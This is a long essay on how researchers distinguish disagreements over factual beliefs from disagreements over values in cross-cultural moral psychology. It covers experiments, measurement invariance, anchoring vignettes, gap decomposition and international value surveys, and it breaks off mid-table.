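2. Write two versions of the story that settle the disputed facts in opposite ways. In one, fish is ordinary food and the husband's spirit is at peace whatever his widow eats. In the other, the fish stirs her appetite, she takes a lover and the spirit suffers.
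3. Ask respondents what happened in the version they read and whether anyone suffered, to check that they have accepted its facts.
4. Collect the verdicts and compare the gap between the groups with the gap for the original story.

Suppose the Hindus and the Americans both accept the first version and both say the widow may eat fish. Then their disagreement over the original story was about beliefs. If the Hindus still condemn her, they object to something other than the suffering, such as her breaking a sacred rule. In the second version, if the Americans believe the spirit suffers and still see nothing wrong, they give its suffering less weight than the Hindus do, or none.

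*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* reports an experiment with some of these features, on sleep aids. Some participants read that sleep aids harm other people, and others read that they help. As a check, 556 participants then rated the effect on others from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful", and the two groups gave very different answers. Participants also rated how far sleep aids were a moral issue for them. The researchers concluded that people moralise such behaviour when they think it causes harm. Few people have strong convictions about sleep aids, though, so these participants had little reason to resist what they read.

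Holden, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Research Findings Can Change Attitudes About Corporal Punishment*, randomly chose some adults to read a brief summary of research on the bad effects of corporal punishment. Approval fell among both parents and non-parents, although parents who spank their children have more reason to resist such research. The declines were small to medium, with an effect size of 0.40 for attitudes in the first of two studies. Some of the approval therefore depended on beliefs about the effects of corporal punishment. Much of it remained, however, and those who still approved may value discipline or parental authority for its own sake, or may not have believed the research.

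An experiment described in Child and Family Blog's *Negative Effects Of Physical Punishment On A Child* suggests that people commonly disbelieve evidence against a practice they approve of. The participants were parents of 2- to 8-year-olds from 41 American states who approved of physical punishment. They stayed committed to it after seeing evidence that linked it to aggression and mental health problems, and the researchers found that discomfort made parents mistrust the science. If a parent disbelieves the evidence and their verdict doesn't change, we can't infer anything about the parent's values, because the parent is still judging the act by the old beliefs.

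This is why the third step matters, but dropping the people who reject the stipulated facts may make the two cultures look more alike than they are, because those people are probably the ones who feel most strongly. It is better to report the gap with and without them, and how many there were in each culture. Some stipulations are also hard to imagine being true. A devout Hindu may find it as hard to imagine that funeral rites do nothing for the dead as a secular American does to imagine a suffering spirit.

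### Offensive acts without a victim

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who admired Shweder's work, tried to get around Turiel's reply by choosing acts that seemed to have no victim and then asking participants whether they saw one. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low socioeconomic status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, the relatively wealthy and westernised Porto Alegre and the much poorer Recife. In one story, a person cleans a toilet with a flag. In another, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. In a third, a man buys a dead chicken every week and has sex with it before cooking it for himself.

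After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt and, if so, who and how. They asked whether someone should stop or punish the person who did the act. They also described two foreign countries, one where people often did it and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were all right.

Students at elite universities mostly regarded the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, moralised them. Haidt makes a stronger claim in the abstract of his dissertation on the same research, *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, where he says that most of these people judged the acts to be universally wrong. People in Recife moralised more than people in Philadelphia, with Porto Alegre in between. But class made a much larger difference than city, so the disagreement was mostly between classes rather than between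 Brazil and the United States. In all three cities, poorer participants moralised more than richer ones.

Among the people who moralised the acts, emotional reactions predicted the verdicts better than ratings of harm did. This is a difficulty for Turiel's account, because if beliefs about harm were producing the condemnation, we would expect the harm ratings to be the better predictor. A fundamental disagreement seems to remain, since many people treat disrespect and disgust as moral reasons, while students at elite universities give them hardly any moral weight.

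Turiel's supporters raise two good objections to the questions Haidt and his colleagues asked. People think breaches of convention should be punished too, so saying that an act should be punished doesn't show that a person considers it immoral. Haidt and his colleagues also left out Turiel's question about whether an authority could make the act permissible.

Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2014) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture whose members had all agreed to allow it. Royzman and his colleagues speculated that Haidt's poorer participants might have had similar trouble with hypothetical questions, in which case their answers would not reflect different values. They did not test this by comparing richer and poorer people.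 But the puzzle result matters for any study that stipulates facts, because respondents must judge a world that differs from their own. Researchers could include a few hypothetical questions on neutral subjects to find out who answers them as intended.

Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues fixed several of these problems in studies published in 2016 and 2020. They used acts like Haidt's, including eating a pet dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple, asked whether anyone was harmed, and stayed close to Turiel's questions about authority and other places. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers to many acts they had called harmless. This is better evidence than Haidt's that some people moralise acts without seeing harm in them, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the cross-cultural question as open.

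In 1991 Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb found something similar when they asked American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many who condemned abortion cited harm to the unborn child, and many who condemned pornography also thought it harmful, so these disputes may rest partly on factual beliefs. But a substantial number said incest was wrong in other countries too and regardless of the law, and they typically appealed to what is psychologically normal, to biological or religious order, or to custom, rather than to harm, justice or rights. The researchers did not ask directly whether incest harms anyone, so some of these students may have had harm in mind as well. Still, the result carries more weight because it does not fit the researchers' own theory.

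### When the verdict comes before the harm

All of these methods rely on people to report what they believe about an act, and people who condemn an act may report more harm because they condemn it. A researcher would then find a difference in factual belief behind almost every moral dispute. If she adjusted the verdicts for the harm each person reported, she could hide a real disagreement about values.

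A dispute over an experiment on table manners shows how hard it is to tell whether a belief about harm or the moral judgment came first. The philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) described a man, Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. Participants tended to think this was wrong even if the hosts had said that anyone could do it, which Nichols attributed to disgust. In 2009 Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. 71% said it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to condemn it even if the hosts allowed it.

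Royzman and his colleagues took this to mean that harm explains the verdict. But the same correlation would appear if people felt disgusted, condemned Bill and only then thought of the harm to the guests. The harm is believable in this case, since it is unpleasant to watch someone spit at dinner, but it is harder to name a victim when a family eats its dead dog at home.

Haidt's interviews on moral dumbfounding suggest that people often reach a moral verdict before they have reasons for it. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and enjoy it. People who condemned the siblings often mentioned harms that the story had ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, many dropped the reason but kept their verdict, saying they knew the act was wrong but could not explain why. If a belief about harm had produced the verdict, giving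 up that belief should have weakened the verdict.

In reply to Haidt, Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people did not believe the siblings in the incest story would come to no harm. Their doubt was reasonable, since a real couple could not know in advance how they would feel afterwards. These people had stopped arguing with the interviewer but kept their doubts, and once the researchers excluded them, very few participants were truly dumbfounded. The story is therefore weak evidence that people hold verdicts without reasons. It is still unclear whether people's doubts produced the verdict or followed from it.

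The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that people who morally condemn an act always see it as harmful. In *The uncensored truth about morality*, Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015) consider why immoral acts always seem to cause harm, especially to children. They start with a British dispute from December 2014, when the film classification board banned pornography that showed certain acts, including consensual spanking. A spokesman said that the board used a tested system for judging what is harmful to minors, but critics replied that the banned acts were harmless. Gray's experiments suggest that people see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs quickly and without deliberation, so the harms they mention need not be excuses invented for an interviewer.

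Gray has since applied the idea to cultural differences. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2025), he and Samuel Pratt argue that people everywhere base moral judgments on perceived harm, and that culture affects what they perceive as harmful. His group similarly attributes much of the moral disagreement between American liberals and conservatives to different assumptions about how vulnerable the environment, marginalised groups, powerful people and the divine are to harm. For example, people will see a victim in sacrilege if they think a god can be harmed, but not otherwise.

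If Gray is right, the people in Haidt's studies who condemned "harmless" acts usually saw a victim, and fewer disagreements are about unshared values than Shweder and Haidt supposed. But his evidence does not remove the difficulty, because a quick, sincere perception of harm can still come from the condemnation. In that case, the victim people report does not independently explain why they think the act is wrong. The results of Berniūnas and his colleagues also count against the claim that harm is *always* present, unless their participants saw harm that they denied when asked.

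The evidence probably supports influence in both directions between factual beliefs and moral verdicts. The experiments on sleep aids and corporal punishment show that beliefs about harm can change moral attitudes. The researchers decided at random who would read what, so participants' earlier verdicts could not have caused the difference between the groups. When people already hold a belief, a researcher can look for signs that they hold it independently of the verdict. If people in Bhubaneswar really think that fish stimulates the appetite, they should expect it to affect wives as well as widows, including wives whose diet nobody minds. A belief that people mention only when condemning widows would be more suspect.

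The wording of questions also matters. "Harm" is close to a thick word, because many people would hesitate to say that an act harmed someone without also implying that it wronged them. Questions about pain, illness, lost money or a soul's fate after death leave less room for people's moral verdicts to affect their answers. But some assumptions about who can be a victim may still be hard to separate from values, for the same reason that "person" is in disputes about abortion.

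### Holding the harm constant

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing stories that involve the same harm but differ in some other way. H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues (2016) varied whether the act was intentional. They worked in eight small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and small farmers, and two Western ones, one urban and one rural. Participants heard about a person who had committed an act such as a theft, a poisoning, a bodily injury or a breach of a food taboo. They then said how good or bad the act was, what others would think of the person, whether the person had acted on purpose, and whether he deserved reward or punishment.

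The question about purpose is a check on whether participants accepted the facts. Intention had a major effect on the verdicts in some societies, including both Western ones, and little or no effect in others. If everyone understood the stories alike, these societies disagree fundamentally about how much it matters that someone meant to do wrong.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture, 2016) that notions such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" may differ too much between cultures for anyone to compare the answers as numbers. He focused on the Yasawa islanders of Fiji, whose results had attracted the most attention because they seemed to judge accidents as harshly as deliberate wrongs. Sperber pointed out that, unlike the other groups, the islanders had judged every story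 about equally mildly, giving answers near the middle of a five-point scale. They may have thought that this was the proper way to respond.

He also thought the researchers should have used what they knew about Yasawan life. The theft in the story involves strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know one another, and they find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Barrett's team had mentioned that people in this part of the Pacific sometimes consider it improper to speculate about other people's reasons. A Yasawan who follows that norm might ignore an intention out of politeness while privately thinking it matters.

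Barrett replied that some, much or even all of the variation could come from different interpretations of the stories. His team had chosen to collect comparable data in many places, and explaining each local pattern would take years more work. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked whether this reply was consistent with the paper's summary, which had reported variation in moral judgments and not merely in answers to questions. His criticism seems right. The Yasawa result in particular is too ambiguous to count as a fundamental disagreement. But Sperber's point about the middle of the scale does not apply to the other societies, which remain reasonable candidates for fundamental disagreement.

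Sperber proposed that anthropologists in each society should first find out whether people judge some harmful acts differently when they are accidental, and judge others the same either way. They could then design experiments to suit local life. He admitted that the results might allow only rough numerical comparisons. Such a study would resemble Brandt's work with the Hopi, repeated in several places with experiments added.

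A narrower study by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) comes closer to isolating a single value. It compared how people judged harmful actions and failures to act that led to the same harm. Western internet users and Maya living in a town in the Mexican state of Chiapas judged the actions to be substantially worse, but Maya in a nearby rural community did not. Ben Fraser and Hauser consider this a more persuasive example of moral disagreement than the well-known studies of honour and insult in the American South, and defenders of those studies also find it compelling.

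A difference in how much harm people see probably doesn't explain this result, because each participant judged actions and omissions that did the same damage. The contrast also isn't simply between Maya and Westerners, since the urban Maya judged much as the internet users did. Some unrecorded belief might still explain the difference. In a small village, for example, people may assume that anyone who fails to prevent an accident must have foreseen it. If further interviews ruled out such beliefs, the rural villagers and their urban neighbours would have a fundamental disagreement about whether doing harm is worse than letting it happen.

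## Measuring how much of a disagreement comes from beliefs and how much from weights

When the two sides of a dispute differ in both beliefs and values, a researcher will want to know how much each difference contributes. In an invented example, two communities, A and B, disagree about moving a frail parent into a care home. People in each community rate from 0 to 10 how much contact with the family the parent would lose and how medically safe the parent would be. They then judge the move from −10 (very wrong) to 10 (very right). The average verdict is 2 in A and −6.4 in B. If people in B expect the parent to lose more contact than people in A do, a short calculation can estimate how much of the 8.4-point gap comes from that expectation.

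The calculation is invalid if the two communities use the numbers differently. A 7 for lost contact might mean "we would see her once a month" in A and "we would see her only on Sundays" in B. So the researcher must first find out which answers are comparable.

### When answers from two cultures are comparable

Psychologists describe an answer to a survey question with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × amount + error

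The amount is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much loss of contact a person really expects. The loading is how far the answer rises when the amount rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose amount is at a fixed reference point, usually the average. Researchers can't observe the amount directly, so they ask several questions about the same thing, preferably at least three, and look at how the answers vary together.

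*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) explains three levels of measurement invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must match in both groups | What nobody can compare if it fails | Possible error about the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together, and the direction of their loadings | Anything | Treating "loss of contact" as one idea when B has two |
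| Metric | The size of the loadings | Correlations and regression weights | Thinking that B gives contact more weight |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Averages | Thinking that B expects a greater loss, or judges more harshly |

Suppose people in B avoid the high end of the scale by halving every rating of lost contact. A fall in their verdict that goes with two points of loss will then appear to go with one, so contact will seem to matter twice as much to them as it does. If they instead add two points to every rating, the estimated weight will stay the same, but they will seem to expect a greater loss than they do. Comparing weights therefore requires only metric invariance, as *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* notes for regression weights in general, while comparing beliefs requires scalar invariance.

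To test for invariance, a researcher fits the equation to all the groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts too. If the fit gets noticeably worse at one of these steps, that level of invariance fails. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) ran this test on a scale of public support for military AI in nine countries. The fit index, which has a maximum of 1, fell by 0.002 with equal loadings and by a further 0.015 with equal intercepts. A common rule tolerates a fall of about 0.01, so the researchers treated their country averages as approximate and relied on associations within each country. When they modelled the scale as two factors instead of one, the second fall was only 0.009, so whether the averages counted as comparable depended partly on the number of factors.

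Questionnaires about morality and values seldom reach the scalar level. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 publications on traits, values and beliefs and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures, although one values questionnaire had partial scalar invariance. The widely used Moral Foundations Questionnaire has had mixed results. According to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, Iurino and Saucier could not establish invariance for its short version across 27 countries, and in most of them the five moral concerns it is meant to measure overlapped too much to tell apart.

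The survey in *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* reached only the configural level with health professionals in California, France and China, so readers cannot tell whether clinicians who score as harsher in one country really are harsher. The clinicians may have understood the wording differently, or felt different pressure to give respectable answers. Some in France and China also answered on paper, while all the Californians answered online.

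Researchers can sometimes still compare groups by letting the parameters of faulty questions differ between groups and holding those of the rest, called anchor items, equal. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) explains that this partial scalar invariance is enough for comparing averages. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* used a similar approach for five questions about good and evil as real forces in the world. The strict tests failed, but an approximate test succeeded once the intercept of one question could vary. However, King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, object that researchers who rely on anchor questions still have to explain how they know those questions are sound.

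Other researchers think the tests themselves are misleading. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that failures come largely from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends, not from different understandings of the questions. If almost everyone in a country chooses the top answer, for instance, the answers hardly vary, leaving little to correlate. *The mismeasure of culture* adds that invariance testing arose from a concern with fairness in selecting individuals, which matters less when comparing societies. It proposes checking whether group averages correlate with other things as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of the critics' main arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The critics respond in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) with a mathematical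 proof of their claim about fixed-end scales.

The critics seem right that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. But the averages may still be misleading, and some ratings are easier to check against outside evidence than others. For example, a researcher can compare ratings of lost contact with the number of visits that residents of local care homes receive, but she has no such record for people's verdicts.

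### Response styles and comparisons with neighbours

Some people tend to agree with any statement, which raises the intercept. Others prefer the ends of a scale, which stretches their answers, or the middle, as Sperber suspected the Yasawa islanders did. If a whole culture shares one of these habits, the habit can look like a moral difference.

Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, were more concerned that people judge themselves against those around them. A man of 5 feet 9 inches will probably feel rather tall where men average 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 will probably feel rather short where they average 6 feet, so their ratings of their own height would rank the shorter man as taller.

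To test this, Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Specialists on Japan had agreed that North Americans are more independent and the Japanese more concerned with relationships. Answers to the standard questions only weakly supported this view. The expected difference was large when participants compared themselves with people from the other country, but it reversed when they compared themselves with their compatriots. The reversal makes sense because a Japanese student who has spent months in Canada may well feel independent by Japanese standards.

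*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* challenges the idea with data from two large international surveys. If people judged their social class only against their compatriots, average ratings should not depend on how rich the country is, but people in richer countries rated themselves higher. Perhaps the effect varies with the question, because "upper class" has a more definite meaning than "independent". It may or may not affect ratings of lost contact. A weekly visit may seem a terrible loss where adult children visit every day, but generous where they visit only at Christmas. A researcher can avoid much of the problem by asking how many visits a month people expect.

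Heine and colleagues consider comparisons within a group safer than comparisons between groups, because members of a group share a standard. This helps with estimating weights, which researchers infer from how verdicts change with ratings inside each community. If a local standard only shifts everyone's ratings by the same number of points, the estimated weights do not change.

### Anchoring vignettes

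King and colleagues proposed measuring differences in how people use a rating scale and then correcting for them. Respondents rate their own situation and those of several fictional people described in short stories called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same stories, so differences in ratings of the fictional people reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

They tried this on a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address their concerns. In one vignette, Moses lacks clean water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. In another, Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who looks set to win. The survey covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones, shortly after Mexican voters removed their ruling party from power. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans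 did. After the correction, the order reversed. 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

In the simplest version of the correction, with two vignettes and no random error, the formula is:

corrected rating = (own rating − lower vignette) ÷ (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Suppose a woman in A rates the loss of contact her mother would suffer at 7. She rates the loss at 3 for a fictional resident whose family visits every day and at 9 for one whose family visits twice a year. Her corrected rating is (7 − 3) ÷ (9 − 3), or about 0.67. A man in B rates his mother's loss at 5, but he rates the same two residents' losses at 1 and 6, so his corrected rating is (5 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1), or 0.8. He therefore expects a greater loss than she does, although his original rating was lower.

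The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the fictional people. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands each story as describing the same level of what is being rated, apart from random error. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of older people's mobility and cognition, and found that neither held between countries. The two can also conflict. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that extra detail helps people understand a story in the same way, but can also make the character less like them, so they rate the character by a different standard than they use for themselves. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee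 and colleagues, 2022) tried pictures in place of text.

Moral verdicts are harder to correct with vignettes. Vignettes work for lost contact because every reader is rating the same fact, such as two visits a year. To correct verdicts in the same way, a researcher would have to assume that everyone finds the act in the vignette equally wrong, which would assume away the kind of disagreement she is looking for. It is safer to correct the ratings of properties and leave the verdicts uncorrected, or to anchor the verdicts only with acts that both communities plainly condemn to the same degree, if she can find any.

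### The verdict equation

Suppose that the ratings pass these checks. The simplest model of a verdict multiplies each property by its weight and adds up the results:

verdict = b + (weight × property) + (weight × property) + …

The constant *b* is the verdict when every listed property is zero. It includes the effects of whatever the researcher left out. If people in B worry about what the neighbours will think and nobody asked them about it, that worry may show up in *b*. A difference in *b* can therefore come from an unrecorded belief or an unrecorded value.

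The next table shows three ways the invented verdicts of 2 and −6.4 could arise. Each pair in brackets lists lost contact first and medical safety second, and *b* is zero throughout.

| Case | Community | Ratings | Weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 8) | (−1, 0.5) | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| 1 | B | (7, 5) | (−1.2, 0.4) | −8.4 + 2 = −6.4 |
| 2 | A | (5, 4) | (−0.4, 1.0) | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| 2 | B | (5, 4) | (−1.6, 0.4) | −8 + 1.6 = −6.4 |
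| 3 | A | (5, 4) | (−0.4, 1.0) | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| 3 | B | (5, 4) | (−1.28, 0) | −6.4 + 0 = −6.4 |

In case 1 the communities have similar values but imagine very different care homes. In case 2 they imagine the same home and both care about contact and safety, but A puts safety first and B puts contact first. In case 3 they don't share the value of safety, because B gives it no weight.

A researcher who asks only whether the move is right cannot distinguish these cases, because the verdicts are identical. If she also asks for the ratings, she can separate case 1 from the other two. To separate case 2 from case 3, she has to learn B's weights by describing different homes and recording how the verdict changes. If she describes a home with the same loss of contact but a safety rating of 8 instead of 4, B's verdict rises to −4.8 in case 2 and stays at −6.4 in case 3.

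She has to estimate two weights and *b*, so she needs at least three different homes, and in practice many more, because people's answers are noisy. The two properties must also vary separately. If every safer home in her stories is also farther from the family, she cannot tell which property people are responding to.

### Splitting the gap

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such gaps in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973. Economists use it to ask, for example, how much of the difference between men's and women's wages comes from differences in experience and how much from differences in what employers pay for experience. Applied to verdicts, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition is:

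gap = (mean weight × difference in property) + (mean property × difference in weight) + difference in *b*

"Mean" here is the halfway point between A and B, and the researcher adds up the first two terms over all the properties. The first term is the part of the gap that comes from beliefs, and the second is the part that comes from weights. For case 1 the working is:

| Property | From beliefs | From weights |
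|---|---|---|
| Lost contact | −1.1 × (2 − 7) = 5.5 | 4.5 × (−1 + 1.2) = 0.9 |
| Medical safety | 0.45 × (8 − 5) = 1.35 | 6.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.65 |
| Total | 6.85 | 1.55 |

Beliefs account for 6.85 of the 8.4 points, or about 82%, and most of that comes from differing beliefs about how much contact the parent would lose. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) also breaks totals down by property. This breakdown shows which fact is most worth checking. If a care home could prove that families visit freely, much of this disagreement might end. But the result depends on accurate ratings, and people's verdicts may have biased them.

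In cases 2 and 3 the ratings do not differ, so the whole gap comes from weights. In case 2 lost contact contributes 5 × 1.2 = 6 points and safety contributes 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. In case 3 they contribute 4.4 and 4. The total is 8.4 in both cases, and only the weights themselves show that B gives safety no weight in case 3.

This affects what could change B's mind. In case 2, B would give a home with little loss of contact (1) and good safety (8) a verdict of 1.6. In case 3, B would give the same home −1.28, and no improvement in safety would raise it. With real data, though, a researcher will rarely estimate a weight of exactly zero and may need a large sample to distinguish a small weight from zero.

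### Whose weights to use

Using the mean weight in the formula is a convention. With A's weights, the difference in beliefs in case 1 accounts for 6.5 points, or 77% of the gap. This is how far A's verdict would fall, from 2 to −4.5, if A came to share B's beliefs. With B's weights, it accounts for 7.2 points, or 86%, which is how far B's verdict would rise, from −6.4 to 0.8, if B came to share A's beliefs. Beliefs explain most of the gap either way, so the choice of weights matters little here.

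The choice of reference group can do more harm elsewhere. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared death rates for men and women in 139 subsets of data on intensive-care patients. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part of the split in 27 subsets, although the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the measurements taken on admission seemed to put men at higher risk when women were the reference group, but at slightly lower risk when men were. The second result could have been due to chance.

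A moral dispute can produce the same reversal. With one property, this happens only if the groups' weights have opposite signs, which means they don't share the value. With several properties, it can happen even when the groups share every value. For example, with the weights from case 2, A might expect loss of contact and safety each to be 4 points higher than B does. This difference in belief makes A's verdict 2.4 points more favourable than B's under A's weights, but 4.8 points less favourable under B's. The mean, −1.2, describes neither community well. Quintero and colleagues' advice to report the results for both reference groups is good here too.

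Another option is to report the joint effect of beliefs and weights as its own term. Starting from B in case 1, adopting A's beliefs alone raises the verdict by 7.2, and adopting A's weights alone raises it by 1.9. Adopting both raises it by 8.4, which is 0.7 less than the sum of the separate effects, so the joint effect is −0.7. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such a joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which takes both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient was added last.

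### Where the scale has its zero

The split between weights and *b* depends on where each rating scale starts. If the researcher in case 2 had numbered the same answers from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10, both communities' ratings would be (6, 5) and their weights would stay the same, but *b* would have to change to −0.6 for A and 1.2 for B to give the same verdicts. Weights would then seem to contribute 10.2 points to the gap and *b* −1.8, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

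The part due to beliefs stays the same, because adding a point to everyone's ratings does not change the differences between them. The sum of the other two parts also stays at 8.4. A researcher can therefore report weights and *b* as a single figure, or choose a meaningful zero. For lost contact, zero could be the parent's current level of contact, so that *b* describes a move that does not reduce it.

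### Prohibitions and interactions

The equation assumes that enough of one property can always make up for another, as long as both have some weight. Someone who accepts an absolute prohibition denies this. Suppose people in B believe that children must never send a parent away, so they rate every care home −10. The best-fitting equation then has a *b* of −10 and weights of zero, as if they did not care about contact or safety. But they may care a great deal about both and think that neither could ever justify the move.

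When a verdict stays at the bottom of the scale, researchers should ask people whether anything would make the move right, such as saving the parent's life. If they say yes, the scale was probably too short. If they say no and hold to it, a single figure for the weight of safety would misrepresent them.

Properties can also interact, so the importance of one depends on the amount of another. Suppose both communities think safety is worth more to a parent who still sees her family, and both multiply the safety rating by a tenth of the contact they believe she will keep. People in A expect 8 points of contact, so an extra point of safety adds 0.8 to their verdict. People in B expect 3, so it adds 0.3. A researcher who fits the simple equation to each community will conclude that A gives safety more weight, though both follow the same rule and differ only in how much contact they expect.

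More flexible models can represent interactions, but they have their own problems. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that common ways of extending the method to nonlinear relationships can attribute a difference to the wrong source. In the intensive-care data, the most complex model Quintero and colleagues tried produced a reversal in 76 of the 139 subsets. A simpler check is to have both communities judge the same fully described homes, some with little contact and some with a lot, and see whether the apparent difference in weights disappears.

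## What international surveys show about shared values and their ranking

To split a moral disagreement into beliefs and weights, a researcher needs many answers from each community about fully described cases. International surveys cover far more of the world but collect much less from each person. In some, people say how important a value such as honesty or obedience is in general, and nations mostly agree. In others, people judge an act named in a word or two, such as divorce, and nations have large disagreements, some of which have grown since the 1980s.

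### How nations rank abstract values

Shalom Schwartz's survey lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers average the ratings into scores for ten broader values, including self-direction, conformity, power, benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone).

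Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared roughly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. On average, benevolence ranked first in all three sets, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. To measure agreement, they correlated each nation's ratings with the average for the other nations in the same set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

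The main exception was Africa, where the mean correlation with the worldwide pattern was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African teachers and students put conformity first on average and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Some of this difference may be noise, because people's answers in a few samples, including ones from Nigeria and Uganda, did not separate all ten values. But the African samples correlated above 0.9 with one another, so they probably share a ranking that differs from the worldwide one. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first.

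Children seem to learn the usual ranking early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that it had already formed among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, who answered a picture-based version of the survey. They came from Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, so the study doesn't show whether children in Nigeria or the Philippines start with the same ranking and later abandon it.

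Even correlations this high leave room for serious disagreement. Suppose two nations rank the same ten values, and one puts its four most important values in the reverse of the other's order. If they agree about the remaining six, the correlation between their rankings is still 0.88, which is also the median rank correlation that Schwartz and Bardi report for the teachers. Disagreement at the top of the list matters most, because hard moral choices often set two important values against each other. Agreement that a low-ranked value such as power is less important than kindness raises the correlation but settles few disputes.

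The averaging hides other disagreements. Schwartz counts both honesty and loyalty as parts of benevolence. A son who would lie to his dying mother out of loyalty and a doctor who insists on honesty could therefore receive the same benevolence score.

### Seven behaviours that societies praise

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because groups need cooperation to survive and so teach it early. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry goes further, arguing that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. His theory predicts that every society will approve of seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property.

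In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether 60 societies regarded seven cooperative behaviours as good. They drew the societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, using a sample designed to represent the world's societies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable description. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. All but one of the 962 judgments they found were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed dominance, though seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

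This is strong evidence against the view that any behaviour a society praises is condemned somewhere else, but weaker evidence that all societies praise all seven. The researchers found an average of 4.4 per society, and found praise for dividing disputed resources in only 9 of the 60. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to thin records, and they found more of the behaviours in societies whose records had more paragraphs. The coding also favoured positive results. A mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval, though the phrase may have been the ethnographer's and not the community's.

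Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary for each behaviour, with entries such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness, and used a computer to count how often the entries appeared in 9,653 paragraphs. The region of the world explained only 0.4% to 5.6% of the variation in these counts, depending on the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each behaviour.

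| Behaviour | Readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 80% |
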